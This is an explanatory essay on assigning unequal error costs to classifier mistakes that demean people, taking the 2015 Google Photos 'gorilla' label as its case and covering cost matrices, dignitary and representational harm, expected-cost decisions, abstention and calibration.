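# Specifying unequal costs for errors that carry dignitary harm

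## The 2015 Google Photos error and the assumption of equal costs

Software that labels pictures or writes text makes some mistakes that are far worse than others. Engineers can account for this by giving each kind of mistake an error cost, a number for how bad it is. They can use these costs to train the software, choose its output and score its performance. Usually they don't, so every wrong answer counts the same.

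The default assumption of equal costs is a poor fit for errors that insult or degrade someone. Dignitary harm is being treated or presented as less worthy of respect, apart from any loss of money, health or opportunity. A person whom a computer labels as an animal may suffer no financial or medical harm but still has good reason to object. Many such errors are grave errors, meaning that they cost far more than an ordinary mistake by the same system. The best-known example is the 2015 Google Photos error.

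### Jacky Alciné's photos

Google launched Photos as a stand-alone app in May 2015. The app automatically sorted a user's pictures by what they showed. WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015) reports that Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old freelance web developer, was scrolling through his pictures on the evening of Sunday 28 June when he noticed the new categories. The software had correctly identified his brother's graduation. It had also grouped pictures of Alciné and a friend, both Black, under the heading "Gorillas", as CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans* reported. Alciné posted a screenshot on Twitter and wrote, "My friend's not a gorilla." He added in a follow-up tweet, which appears in HuffPost's *Google Apologizes For Tagging Photos Of Black People As ‘Gorillas'* (2015), that the label turned up only on photos of him with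 this friend.

About two hours after the first tweet, Yonatan Zunger, Google's chief architect of social, asked Alciné for permission to examine the data in his account. *Google says sorry for racist auto-tag in photo app* (The Guardian, 2015) quotes later tweets in which Zunger thanked Alciné and said the company was working on better recognition of dark-skinned faces and on "words to be careful about in photos of people". On the Wednesday, a Google spokeswoman told the BBC that the company was "appalled and genuinely sorry" and was taking immediate action to stop this type of result from appearing.

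Zunger's two lines of work were better recognition, which makes the mistake rarer, and a list of words to be careful about, which is a way to treat some mistakes as worse than others but doesn't improve recognition. How the software gets from a picture to a label helps explain why a photo app might have lacked such a distinction between mistakes.

### From a picture to a label

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photo, to one or more classes from a fixed list. Chuck Rosenberg (2013) described an earlier Google photo classifier in *Improving Photo Search*. His team began with about 2,000 classes, based on the most popular labels on the company's social network, and launched with the 1,100 that the system could label most precisely. The classes ranged from "car" and "polar bear" to "kiss" and "meal". For each class, the team used about 5,000 training images mined from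 the web. The 2015 app may have differed in detail, but this is the general pattern.

A classifier computes a probability for every class a photo might belong to. In the simplest design the probabilities add up to 1, for example 0.7 for "dog", 0.2 for "wolf" and 0.1 spread over everything else. A separate rule then turns them into a label, usually by choosing the class with the highest probability.

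The probabilities are useful only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that events given probability *p* occur in a fraction *p* of cases. For example, about 70 percent of the photos to which a well-calibrated classifier gives 0.7 for "dog" show dogs.

Developers usually judge the finished labels by accuracy, the share of cases in which the label is right. A fuller record is the confusion matrix, a table of how often each true class received each predicted class. Here is an invented one, for 1,000 photos and only three classes:

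| What the photo shows | Labelled "person" | Labelled "statue" | Labelled "gorilla" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person (900 photos) | 890 | 9 | 1 |
| Statue (60 photos) | 6 | 54 | 0 |
| Gorilla (40 photos) | 2 | 0 | 38 |

The correct labels lie on the diagonal and add up to 982, so accuracy is 98.2 percent. If two entries in the top row were swapped, so that one person got the label "statue" and nine got "gorilla", accuracy would still be 98.2 percent. Only someone who read the whole table would see the change.

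A cost matrix (also called a loss matrix) has the same layout, but each cell holds the cost of giving that label to that kind of photo. Multiplying the two tables cell by cell and adding the products gives the total cost of the classifier's mistakes. Costs are uniform when every wrong answer has the same cost, say 1, and every right answer costs 0. With these uniform costs, both versions of the invented classifier have a total cost of 18, the number of errors. If labelling a person as a gorilla cost 100 instead (a figure chosen for illustration), the total would be 117 for the version that makes this error once and 909 for the version that makes it nine times.

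### Why the usual training loss does not depend on the wrong label

Developers train a classifier on pictures whose correct labels they already have. They adjust its internal numbers, in a great many small steps, so as to lower a score called the loss. For classifiers the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class:

loss = −ln *p*(correct class)

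The loss depends only on the probability that the classifier gives the correct class. It is 0.105 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.303 when it is 0.1.

If a classifier gives a photo of a person a probability of 0.4 for "person" and 0.6 for a single wrong label, the loss is −ln 0.4, or 0.916, whether the wrong label is "statue" or "gorilla". If the app shows the most probable label, either label counts as one error when accuracy is measured. The loss also doesn't depend on how the 0.6 is divided among wrong labels. If it were split evenly among six of them, at 0.1 each, the loss would still be 0.916, although "person" would now be the most probable label and the app would show the right one.

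Like the loss itself, the training steps don't account for which wrong class is worse. In the standard design, the network computes a raw score for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to a wrong class's raw score equals the probability that the class received. If "gorilla" received a probability of 0.6, the training step pushes its score down with a strength of 0.6, and it would push the score for "statue" down with the same strength if "statue" had received that probability.

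A photo app may also let one picture carry several labels, and the developers can then treat each label as its own yes-or-no question. A false label with probability 0.6 still adds −ln(1 − 0.6) to the loss, which is again 0.916, whatever the label is.

Cross-entropy takes no account of how offensive an error is, but it does reward calibrated probabilities, meaning ones that match the true frequencies. Suppose that 40 percent of all photos with a certain look show people. The average loss on those photos is lowest when the classifier gives "person" a probability of exactly 0.4. A developer who wants to know how likely a photo is to show a person has no obvious reason to want a different number just because one of the alternative labels is offensive.

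The offensive alternative matters when the software has to choose a label. Under uniform costs, the expected cost of a label is the probability that it is wrong. In the example above, "person" has an expected cost of 0.6 and "gorilla" has one of 0.4, so "gorilla" is the choice with the lower expected cost. Choosing the most probable class is therefore the best possible rule when all errors cost the same. A developer who uses this rule has adopted uniform costs, even if no one wrote down a cost matrix.

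### Russell's diagnosis

In *Human Compatible* (2019), a critique of building machines that pursue a fixed objective, Stuart Russell explains the Google case mainly by the assumption that all errors are equally costly. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard textbook on artificial intelligence, separates two jobs that a classifier can do. It can supply probabilities to the rest of a system, such as a 70 percent chance that a dog is a Norfolk terrier and a 30 percent chance that it is a Norwich terrier. Russell finds nothing wrong with training for accuracy in that job, and adds that even a safe superintelligent machine would need perception as accurate and well calibrated as possible. A classifier can also put labels on a website by itself. Posting a label is an action with consequences, so unless every label is sure to be right, somebody has to specify what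 each possible mistake costs.

Russell concedes that it is unclear exactly how the error happened, but he thinks it "almost certain" that Google's algorithm minimised a fixed loss function that "assigned equal cost to any error". Such a function would have counted labelling a person as a gorilla as no worse than mistaking a Norfolk terrier for a Norwich terrier. He observes that this can't have been what Google or its users wanted, as the public relations disaster showed. In his 2019 slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell says a little more loosely that the old approach was to minimise loss with "(typically) a uniform loss matrix".

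The word "typically" is apt because Russell is inferring from common practice. He cites no internal Google document, and the company's public statements from that week don't mention a loss function. Still, Google's description of its earlier classifier fits his claim fairly well. Rosenberg listed "reasonable errors" among the classifier's good qualities, meaning errors a person might make between things that look alike. His examples include mistaking a donkey for a dog and a banana slug for a snake. By this standard of visual resemblance, mistaking a human being for another large primate is also a reasonable error, and Rosenberg's post doesn't distinguish errors that amuse people from errors that degrade them.

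According to the same post, Rosenberg's team dropped some 900 classes because it wanted to show only labels that were very likely to be right. The team preferred leaving a photo unlabeled to labeling it wrongly, so it must have regarded a wrong label as worse than a missing one, and in that respect Google's costs in 2013 were not uniform. But the post gives no sign that the team ranked some wrong labels as worse than others, which is the ranking the Alciné case called for. Zunger described work on "words to be careful about" as longer-term, which also suggests that in June 2015 the company had no such list or only an incomplete one.

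The photo site Flickr had made a similar error in May 2015, The Guardian recalled, putting tags such as "ape" and "animal" on pictures of Black people. A Flickr spokesperson said that when users delete an incorrect tag, the algorithm learns from the mistake. A deletion is evidence that the tag was wrong, but by itself it doesn't show how serious the error was. A user who removes "ape" from a portrait sends the same signal as one who removes "tulip" from a picture of a rose.

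Filling in a full cost matrix by hand would have been a large job because, as Russell notes, thousands of labels give rise to millions of potentially distinct costs. Even Google's 1,100 classes in 2013 yield about 1.2 million ordered pairs (1,100 × 1,099). Russell proposes that the algorithm treat the costs as uncertain, ask people about them where it matters, and decline to label an image when too much is in doubt.

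### Data, lighting and testing

Others have explained the error without mentioning costs. In The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023), two former Google employees who had worked on the technology said the system did badly on darker skin because the company had collected too few photos of Black people to train it. They also said Google had not asked enough employees to test the feature before its launch. Testing can catch this type of error. The newspaper reports that years later Google's Nest home-security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal tests, and that the company fixed the problem before users had access to the product.

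Zunger gave a more optical explanation at the time, mentioning obscured faces and the different contrast processing that different skin tones and lighting require. He also said that the company's software had at one time labelled people of every race as dogs, for much the same reasons. Alciné's observation that the label appeared only on photos with one friend is compatible with this explanation, since it suggests that something about particular images mattered. But that is one user's account, and none of these reports gives a rate at which the app mislabelled Black people or anyone else, so it is hard to say how much of the error was due to scarce data and how much to lighting.

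Whatever the split, this is all compatible with Russell's diagnosis. Training data, image processing and testing affect how often a classifier gives a high probability to "gorilla" for a photo of a person, while costs affect what the system does about the risk that remains. Zunger's example of people labelled as dogs illustrates the difference. The same weakness in recognition may cause both that error and the gorilla label, and a better training set may fix both. But a developer who expects some errors to remain has a much stronger reason to guard against the gorilla label, which, as the newspaper put it, "echoes centuries of racist tropes".

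Even with better data, some errors will survive because of the scale. Suppose better data cut the rate of this mistake from one in 100,000 photos of people to one in a million. A service that handles a billion such photos would still make the mistake a thousand times. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, told The New York Times that with billions of users, even a one-in-a-billion glitch will surface. Google's early remedy was to stop the app from labelling anything as a gorilla, which required no new training images.

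Costs can't make up for bad data either, because they are applied to the classifier's probabilities. Suppose 1,000 photos each get a probability of 0.95 for "gorilla" and 950 of them show gorillas. The classifier is perfectly calibrated at that level, yet the other 50 could all be photos of Black users, for which the right probability was close to zero. A designer who relied on the 0.95 would badly underestimate the risk of mislabeling Black users. If the designer responded by leaving doubtful photos unlabeled, Black users would find more of their photos unsorted than white users would, until someone also improved the training set.

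## Which errors harm dignity, and why a table of classes cannot list them

The 2015 label was so plainly an insult that nobody needed a definition to recognize it. Many other errors are harder to judge. If an app tags a family's traditional wedding clothes as "costume", or a female doctor as "nurse", a developer setting error costs has to decide whether this is an ordinary mistake or something worse. The developer needs some account of what an affront to dignity is, and also a table that can record the answer, which a table of classes can't do.

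### Dignity in law and philosophy

Courts already award damages for some affronts to dignity. American lawyers group several torts, which are civil wrongs for which the victim can sue, as "dignitary torts". Gregory Keating's 2018 review for Jotwell, an online law journal, lists offensive battery, defamation, false imprisonment, intentional infliction of emotional distress and four kinds of invasion of privacy. One of his examples is *Fisher v. Carrousel Motor Hotel*, in which a white maître d' snatched a plate from a Black patron's hand while ejecting him because of his race. In Keating's view, the gesture was offensive because it expressed contempt and asserted superior racial status.

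Lawyers have said much less about the idea that unites the list. Kenneth Abraham and G. Edward White, in *The Puzzle of the Dignitary Torts* (2018), complain that dignity has gone "unanalyzed and undebated" in this branch of law. They mainly blame the common law, in which judges develop one cause of action at a time instead of starting from a general concept. Keating is not convinced, since judges working in the same way turned negligence into a general principle. The problem may be the concept itself, because "dignity" can mean the bearing that goes with a rank, such as a butler's, or the equal worth of every human being. Dignitary harm, in the sense of being treated as less worthy of respect, assumes the second meaning.

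The individual torts are more exact, but they fit software errors badly. A defamation plaintiff typically has to prove a false and defamatory statement, publication to a third party and at least negligence, according to EFF's legal guide *Defamation*. The gorilla label appeared in Alciné's own account, and he made it public himself. The LSU Law Center's *Elements of Intentional Infliction of Emotional Distress* lists extreme and outrageous conduct that is intentional or reckless and causes severe distress. An unforeseen classifier error is unlikely to qualify. A developer who gave extra weight only to errors that could lose a lawsuit would probably have given none to this one.

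Deborah Hellman argues in *When is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that drawing distinctions between people is wrong when it demeans any of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of her view, an act demeans if it expresses that a person or group has lower moral status, and if whoever performs it has enough social power for the expression to have force. She thinks an employer who requires female staff to wear cosmetics demeans them by conveying that a woman's body is there for others to enjoy.

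Stephen Kershnar explains in his review, *Deborah Hellman, When Is Discrimination Wrong?*, that what an act expresses depends on context and convention, so a distinction is more likely to demean people when it singles out a group with a history of mistreatment. On Hellman's account, neither the actor's intention nor the target's feelings determine whether an act is demeaning. The account therefore suits software fairly well, because Google could demean Alciné without anyone at Google meaning to. But Hellman holds that the correct reading of an act is the one people would reach under ideal conditions for judging, and Kershnar points out that she leaves those conditions largely unexplored, so developers get a definition from her but no procedure for applying it.

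Kershnar also thinks the theory is false. He thinks an act wrongs a person only if it infringes a claim, such as a right over their body or property, or perhaps if it treats them unfairly, and a demeaning act need not do either. Other philosophers think discrimination is wrong because it reflects prejudice, reduces freedom or leads to worse outcomes. A developer doesn't have to resolve much of this dispute, because error costs reflect how much reason there is to avoid an output, and there can be strong reason not to demean people even if doing so doesn't violate their rights.

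### Representational harm

Computer scientists started from a different distinction, between allocational and representational harm. Allocational harm occurs when a system unfairly deprives members of a social group of opportunities or resources, such as jobs or loans. Representational harm occurs when a system's outputs affect how people regard a group, and so the group's standing in society. For example, a search engine caused representational harm when it returned pornographic sites for "Black girls" but not for "white girls". *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023), a review of 172 articles and frameworks, describes the two concepts as dominant in machine learning since 2017. It adds three categories: worse service for some groups, harm between people, and harm to society at large.

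Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, break representational harm down for image tagging, the task that Google Photos performed. They identify four types and one further concern:

| Type | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reifying | Treats the boundaries of a social group as natural and fixed | Infers gender from appearance and allows only two answers |
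| Stereotyping | Reproduces an over-generalised belief about a group | Tags female doctors as "nurse" |
| Demeaning | Suggests that a group's members deserve less respect | Tags Black people as "gorilla", or a religious group's wedding clothing as "costume" |
| Erasing | Fails to recognise a group or things bound up with its identity | Doesn't apply "person" to people wearing hijabs, or has no tag for a menorah |
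| Denying self-identification | Assigns people to a group without their involvement or consent | Misgenders someone on the basis of a photo |

Katzman and colleagues regard denied self-identification as a harm to individuals that can cause any of the other four harms, which concern the standing of whole groups. Representational harm therefore differs somewhat from dignitary harm. A chatbot that falsely accuses someone of a crime can degrade that person without lowering the standing of any group. A system that names European dishes but tags Asian ones only as "food" commits erasure, though the insult to any one person is slight. The two kinds of harm overlap most in the demeaning category.

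A racial epithet is insulting on any photo, so a developer can delete it from the list of tags. In a demeaning pairing, a label that is harmless in itself becomes degrading when attached to a particular person or group. Katzman and colleagues observe that when a photo was tagged "gorilla", neither the tag nor the photo would have been a problem in isolation. The tag degrades people because of a long history of dehumanising Black people by likening them to gorillas. "Costume" can also form a demeaning pairing, though it is a perfectly good tag for a Halloween party. A developer who read through every tag, and then looked through every photo, could still miss both pairings.

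### What an output expresses and what people feel

On Hellman's view, the harm of a demeaning label would lie in what the label expresses, but it could also lie in what people feel when they see it. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) separates what an output does from its effects on the world. Speech act theory treats speaking as a kind of action. "Can you pass the salt?" is a request, and one of its effects may be that someone passes the salt. In the paper's terms, an output demeans a group when it disempowers its members by marking them as different from others, for instance by equating them with animals. The harm is an effect of that act, which further entrenches a harmful social hierarchy. Chien and Danks (2024), whose taxonomy the paper discusses, instead locate the harm in people's psychological states, such as stress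 and feelings about their own identity.

The two accounts agree about many errors but differ in less typical cases. They agree about Alciné's label, which expressed contempt, whatever anyone intended, and understandably upset him.

Suppose the app puts the gorilla label on a photo that nobody ever opens. There is no harm if the harm is a feeling, but if it lies in the label's meaning, the insult is complete as soon as the software assigns the label. Adam Slavny and Tom Parr defend something like the second view in *Harmless Discrimination*. They imagine Helen, a Cambridge admissions officer who rejects applicants with dark skin because she dislikes their company, but secretly arranges an extra place at Oxford for each of them. The applicants like Oxford just as much, and nobody finds out. Slavny and Parr conclude that Helen still acts wrongly, and note that an affront to someone's dignity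 need not cause distress. But the example is persuasive largely because Helen is prejudiced, and a classifier has no motives. Corvi and colleagues say that entrenchment happens when a system generates the output, but it is hard to see how a label that nobody reads could entrench anything. For software, the case of the unseen label seems to support the view that effects matter.

The disagreement also affects the ratio between the costs of demeaning and ordinary errors. Suppose users look at one labelled photo in ten, and an error that is seen has a cost of 1 if it is ordinary and 100 if it is demeaning. If only seen errors count, the expected costs are 0.1 and 10, so the demeaning error is still 100 times as bad. If the demeaning error has a cost of 100 whether or not anyone sees it, but the ordinary error matters only when seen, the ratio rises to 1,000. A developer who thinks the harm lies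 in the label's meaning should therefore be relatively more cautious with labels that people rarely look at.

A tag can also be accurate and still degrade someone. Katzman and colleagues cite systems that tend to tag men with professions and women with features of their appearance. Every tag may be correct, but together they present looks as what matters about women. Tagging a march of women suffragists as "people", "walking" and "street" is also accurate, but it leaves out the injustice the women were marching against. Corvi and colleagues even count some praise as demeaning, such as admiring a whole group for being brave. Truth is an absolute defence to defamation, according to the EFF guide, but on either account of dignitary harm an accurate tag can do harm. Giving some correct labels a cost above zero would help with a tag that is degrading on its own, but not with the tags about appearance,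 where the harm comes from a pattern across thousands of photos.

The accounts disagree most sharply about a wrong tag that offends only because of prejudice. In 2012, a New York appeals court considered a spoken version of this error, in a suit by a man over a false rumour that he was gay or bisexual. He blamed the rumour for his breakup with his girlfriend. Slander plaintiffs in New York generally have to show a financial loss, unless the law presumes that the type of statement is damaging, as it does for accusations of serious crime. Earlier courts had also presumed damage from false claims of homosexuality. In *Yonaty v Mincolla*, Justice Mercure (2012) ended that presumption because it rested on the "flawed premise" that being gay is shameful, and the court dismissed the case.

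The man may well have been hurt, so the error would have a high cost on an account based on feelings. On Hellman's account it is hard to call the statement demeaning, since it places him among people who are his moral equals. The same goes for a photo app that wrongly tags a straight man as gay. The tag denies him the chance to identify himself, but it doesn't present him as less worthy of respect. If a developer found that straight users mind this error more than gay users mind the reverse one, and wrote the difference into the cost matrix, the costs would imply that being gay is a disgrace. Giving the gorilla label a high cost doesn't create this problem, because doing so insults nobody.

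This is a good reason to judge which errors count as affronts by their meaning. People's feelings can still help show how serious an affront is, and surveys can collect evidence of them. A developer can also count other consequences separately. Mercure left open the possibility of suing over a rumour that causes a proven financial loss, and Katzman and colleagues warn that group tags can expose people to violence, surveillance and loss of employment. Where being thought gay is dangerous, falsely tagging someone as gay deserves a high cost because of that danger.

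### The size and shape of the cost matrix

At ten seconds for each of the 999,000 possible confusions, filling in a cost matrix for 1,000 classes by hand would take 2,775 hours, or about 69 forty-hour weeks. Size alone doesn't rule out such a matrix, because a developer could give every error a cost of 1 and then raise the cost of a few hundred exceptions.

The bigger difficulty is that the rows and columns leave out much of what determines the cost. An ordinary cost matrix has only two inputs:

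cost = *C*(label, true class)

For dignitary harm the cost is closer to this:

cost = *C*(label, true class, group depicted, history, audience)

The gorilla label is far worse on a photo of a Black person than on one of a white person, but the class "person" covers both, so a single entry has to stand for both. If that entry is an average, then the smaller a minority is, the lower the cost assigned to insulting it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the label has a cost of 1,000 on a photo of a Black person and 10 on any other, and that 10 percent of the people in users' photos are Black. The average is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 10, or 109. If the share were 1 percent, the average would be 19.9.

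A developer can avoid this by using the highest figure for everyone. That works for "gorilla", since nobody wants that label on a photo of any person, but it works badly for "costume". If the "costume" label has a cost of 1,000 whenever the true class is "clothing", even a 5 percent chance that a Halloween outfit is ordinary clothing gives an expected cost of 50, so the app will rarely use the label.

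Alternatively, the developer could split the classes by group. Splitting 1,000 classes among 20 groups would give 20,000 classes and about 400 million possible confusions. The software would also have to infer each person's group, usually from appearance. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, report that data on group membership is largely unavailable. People often decline to supply it, and guesses by human labellers or algorithms are less accurate. Even in a system meant to avoid demeaning people, guessing would introduce two of the problems in the table above, because it reifies groups by treating their boundaries as visible facts and assigns people identities without asking them.

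History and audience are even harder to include, because they aren't in the photo. In the New York case, Mercure quoted a 1947 ruling that a statement harmless in one age may be highly damaging in another. A statement can also become less damaging over time. In 1984, another New York appeals court still treated a false claim of homosexuality as presumptively damaging, citing the "social opprobrium" of the time. A cost matrix filled in that year would have needed revising by 2012, even if the classifier and the photos had stayed the same.

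Katzman and colleagues think it is probably impossible to identify every problematic pairing in advance, even with extensive background knowledge. The task is harder still for systems that write captions, because a cost matrix could not have a column for every possible caption. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, point out that such systems typically have an open-ended vocabulary and can attach adjectives and verbs to particular people in a picture.

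Facebook used a simpler scheme for its automatic alt text, the image descriptions that screen readers read aloud to blind people. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs the policy from public sources. Facebook started with the 200 concepts that its human annotators most often found prominent in photos, then removed 103 of them, including gender terms and adjectives such as "young" and "happy". The software displayed one of the remaining 97 only if it was about 80 percent confident, and for a few sensitive concepts the threshold was as high as 98 percent. This scheme needs one setting per tag, while a full matrix needs one per pair of classes. However, each tag's threshold is the same for every photo, so a stricter threshold for "costume" would apply to both weddings and Halloween parties.

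### The cost of leaving a tag out

Removing a tag prevents it from demeaning anyone, but it can also erase people. Katzman and colleagues describe this as a tension between remedies. If a developer removes the tags for a religion's clothing and artifacts because the software might misapply them, the religion disappears from search results and photo albums. Removing whole images carries the same risk. When Tumblr banned adult content, it also took down posts from queer communities. Google's removal of "gorilla" did less harm because it mainly affected people with photos of gorillas.

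Omissions matter more to people who can't see the picture. Research reviewed by Hanley and colleagues found that blind and low-vision users of social networks want to know the gender, race and physical appearance of people in photos. In another study, such users generally thought concrete visual details more appropriate than identity categories, but said the categories might be worth including when they were central to a photo's meaning. Companies have often provided less detail than this. In 2020 Google stopped returning "man" and "woman" from its image-labelling service, saying that nobody can infer gender from appearance. The accessibility advocate Chancey Fleet called Facebook's descriptions "famously useless in the blind community". When an artist tried the Facebook tool on a photo of President Kennedy's motorcade just before his assassination, it returned "Ten people, car."

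Tagging errors can harm different people. Wang and colleagues distinguish the people in an image from the people who receive the caption, and measure only harms to the people in the image. A wrong tag may insult the person in the photo, while a missing tag leaves a blind reader with less information than a sighted user gets. Katzman and colleagues suggest that developers might reasonably remove a tag from a social media platform but keep it in a tool for blind users, if they decide that erasure is worse there than an occasional wrong tag. Accuracy still matters in such a tool, because a blind reader can't check a doubtful tag against the picture.

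## Choosing an output when errors cost unequal amounts

Even a rough set of costs can change what an app displays without any retraining. The classifier outputs the same probabilities, and a rule that accounts for the costs uses them to choose a label. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, recommends training on the data as given and applying the costs afterwards.

### The rule of least expected cost

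For each label the app could show, multiply its cost under each possible truth by the probability of that truth, and add up the products. Then show the label with the smallest sum. In symbols, the expected cost of output *i* is

Σ *p*(*j*) × *C*(*i*, *j*)

where the sum runs over every possible truth *j*, *p*(*j*) is the probability of that truth, and *C*(*i*, *j*) is the cost of output *i* when *j* is true.

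Suppose a photo shows either a person or a gorilla. In this invented example, labeling a person "gorilla" costs 10,000, labeling a gorilla "person" costs 1, and a correct label costs nothing. If the classifier gives "gorilla" a probability of 99 percent, that label has an expected cost of 0.01 × 10,000, or 100, while "person" has an expected cost of 0.99 × 1, or 0.99. The app should therefore show "person", although that label is almost certainly wrong.

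According to Elkan, the essence of cost-sensitive decisions is that it can be best to act as if one class is true even when another is more probable. For example, it can be best for a bank to refuse a large credit card transaction that is most likely legitimate.

With two classes, the rule reduces to a single threshold. If *p* is the probability of a gorilla, the label "gorilla" costs (1 − *p*) × 10,000 on average and "person" costs *p* × 1. The two are equal when *p* is 10,000/10,001, or about 99.99 percent, and above that the app should show "gorilla". Elkan's general formula also allows for correct labels that have a cost:

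threshold = (*C*(g, p) − *C*(p, p)) / (*C*(g, p) − *C*(p, p) + *C*(p, g) − *C*(g, g))

The letter g stands for gorilla and p for person, and the first letter in each bracket is the label. Uniform costs give a threshold of 1/2, which matches the usual practice of showing the more probable class.

Multiplying every cost by the same positive number does not change the threshold, so the 10,000 is a ratio with no unit. It means that one person labelled as a gorilla is as bad as 10,000 gorillas labelled as people. A developer who finds that ratio far too high or far too low has a reason to change it.

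The costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's credit card example, approving a fraudulent transaction loses the whole amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2 percent of it. Refusing a fraudulent transaction is worth $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 purchase once the probability of fraud passes about 15 percent, but a $1,000 purchase once it passes about 4 percent. A photo app could also use a higher cost for some photos than for others if it has the relevant information, as a bank always does because it knows the size of the transaction.

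### Abstention

An app can leave the photo unlabelled instead of choosing between "person" and "gorilla". This is abstention, which means giving no answer or passing the case to a human. C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* summarises his model, in which declining to answer has its own cost and a system should decline whenever the expected cost of its best answer is higher.

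Let abstaining cost 0.1 in the gorilla example. The table gives the expected cost of each output at several probabilities:

| Probability of a gorilla | Show "gorilla" | Show "person" | Abstain | Cheapest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,500 | 0.05 | 0.1 | "person" |
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.1 | abstain |
| 99% | 100 | 0.99 | 0.1 | abstain |
| 99.995% | 0.5 | about 1 | 0.1 | abstain |
| 99.9995% | 0.05 | about 1 | 0.1 | "gorilla" |

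The label "gorilla" now has the lowest expected cost only if (1 − *p*) × 10,000 is below 0.1, so the probability of a person must be under 0.00001, or one in 100,000. Without abstention the limit was about one in 10,000. The limit for the insulting label is now stricter because abstaining has a lower cost than calling a gorilla a person. Abstention also makes the app less likely to label a gorilla "person", because it now shows that label only when the probability of a gorilla is below 10 percent.

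Abstention alone wouldn't have this effect. In the simplest version of Chow's model, every error costs the same. If that cost is 1 and abstaining costs 0.1, the system answers whenever its top probability is above 90 percent, so it would apply the label "gorilla" at 99 percent. Google's 2013 practice of showing only labels that were very likely to be right has the same weakness, because it still shows an insulting label if the system gives it a high enough probability.

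The same arithmetic can be used to calculate the cost ratio implied by an existing threshold. Showing a tag only above 80 percent confidence implies that a wrong tag is 5 times as bad as a missing one. At 98 percent, the highest threshold in Facebook's alt text, the ratio is 50. In the gorilla example, it is 100,000.

The cost of abstaining is easy to get wrong, and it deserves as much care as the cost of the insult because only their ratio matters here. Elkan warns that people often measure different entries of a cost matrix from different baselines. He found this mistake in a widely used set of German loan data, whose cost matrix assigned a higher cost to refusing a good customer than to refusing a bad one. A refusal leaves the bank with the same money either way, so the two entries should have been equal.

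A developer of a photo app could make a similar mistake by reasoning that a blank costs 0.1 on a photo of a gorilla, because a useful label is missing, but nothing on a photo of a person, because it has prevented an insult. The blank would then never cost more than the label "person", whatever the photo showed. Elkan points out that it is optimal never to choose an output if some alternative costs the same or less in every case, so the app would have no reason to label anyone "person" again. The matrix already includes the insult in the 10,000 for the label "gorilla", so the developer shouldn't count it again by lowering the cost of a blank.

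### How good the probabilities have to be

The rule works only if the classifier's probabilities match actual frequencies, even when they are as small as 0.00001. Suppose a classifier gives "person" that probability on each photo in a batch, but one in 1,000 of the photos shows a person. The true expected cost of the label "gorilla" is then 10, which is 100 times the cost of abstaining. A developer who has never had to distinguish such small probabilities may not notice the error, because both round to zero in ordinary use.

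Standard calibration checks can miss it too, because many examine only the probability of the top label. *h-calibration* (2025) distinguishes this narrow property from calibration in general. Suppose a classifier gives "gorilla" a probability of 99 percent on a set of photos and is right 99 percent of the time. If calling a chimpanzee a gorilla costs 1 and calling a person a gorilla costs 10,000, the expected cost of the label is 0.01 when the remaining 1 percent of photos all show chimpanzees and 100 when they all show people. Top-label calibration is perfect in both cases, so the developer needs the small probability of "person" to tell which one applies.

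A classifier's probabilities also depend on the mix of photos it learned from. Google's 2013 classifier learned from about 5,000 images per class, but users take far more pictures of people than of gorillas. Elkan proves a theorem for correcting a probability for such a difference, assuming that the photos within each class look the same in training and in use. For two classes, the correction multiplies the odds by the change in the classes' relative frequency. Suppose a classifier that learned from equal numbers of people and gorillas gives a photo a 99.999 percent probability of "gorilla", or odds of 99,999 to 1. If users have 10,000 photos of people for every photo of a gorilla, the corrected odds are only about 10 to 1. The chance of a person is then about 9 percent, and the expected cost of the label is about 909. Without the correction, the photo would seem to meet the strictest threshold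 in the example, and the developer would show the label.

Checking the result takes a lot of data. A tester who found no people in 300,000 photos that the classifier labeled as gorillas with the required confidence could be about 95 percent sure that the true rate was below one in 100,000. (At exactly that rate, the chance of finding none would be 0.99999 to the power 300,000, or about 5 percent.) An ordinary test set contains few photos that the classifier takes for gorillas with near certainty.

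*ShiftGuard* (2026) gives some idea of how far classifiers are from this standard. An image classifier made 708 errors on 10,000 test images (7.08 percent). When the researchers kept only the 5,000 predictions with the most concentrated probabilities, 8 errors remained (0.16 percent). That is still 160 times the 0.001 percent that the gorilla example allows. Most mistakes aren't insults, but even if only one in a hundred of the remaining errors were grave, the rate of grave errors would be 0.0016 percent, which is still above the limit.

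For ordinary errors, abstention already works well. The same researchers used 1,000 images to set a threshold meant to keep the error rate among accepted predictions below 5 percent. The system then accepted about 85 percent of the test images and got 2.05 percent of those wrong. A sample of 1,000 is enough for a 5 percent target but far too small for a 0.001 percent target.

*CropCop* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a 120-class model that recognises plant diseases and related conditions. A compressed version of the model made 82 errors with a confidence above 0.95 and 18 above 0.99, but none above 0.999, so a cut-off at 0.999 would have stopped every error in that test. However, the test images came from the same fixed collection as the rest of the data, and the paper warns that its calibration figures don't describe the model's confidence on other kinds of images. Users of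 a photo app upload pictures taken in varied light and with many different cameras.

Calibration seems to be generally weaker on unusual inputs. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) compared methods for two-class problems and found that they were well calibrated where data were plentiful. On rare and unusual cases they were poorly calibrated, unless the truth happened to match the way the method extrapolated. Scores averaged over the whole test set didn't necessarily reveal the problem, because the set contained so few of these cases. An unusual photo doesn't always get an extreme probability, but the dangerous case for a photo app is an unusual portrait on which the classifier is nearly certain of the wrong answer.

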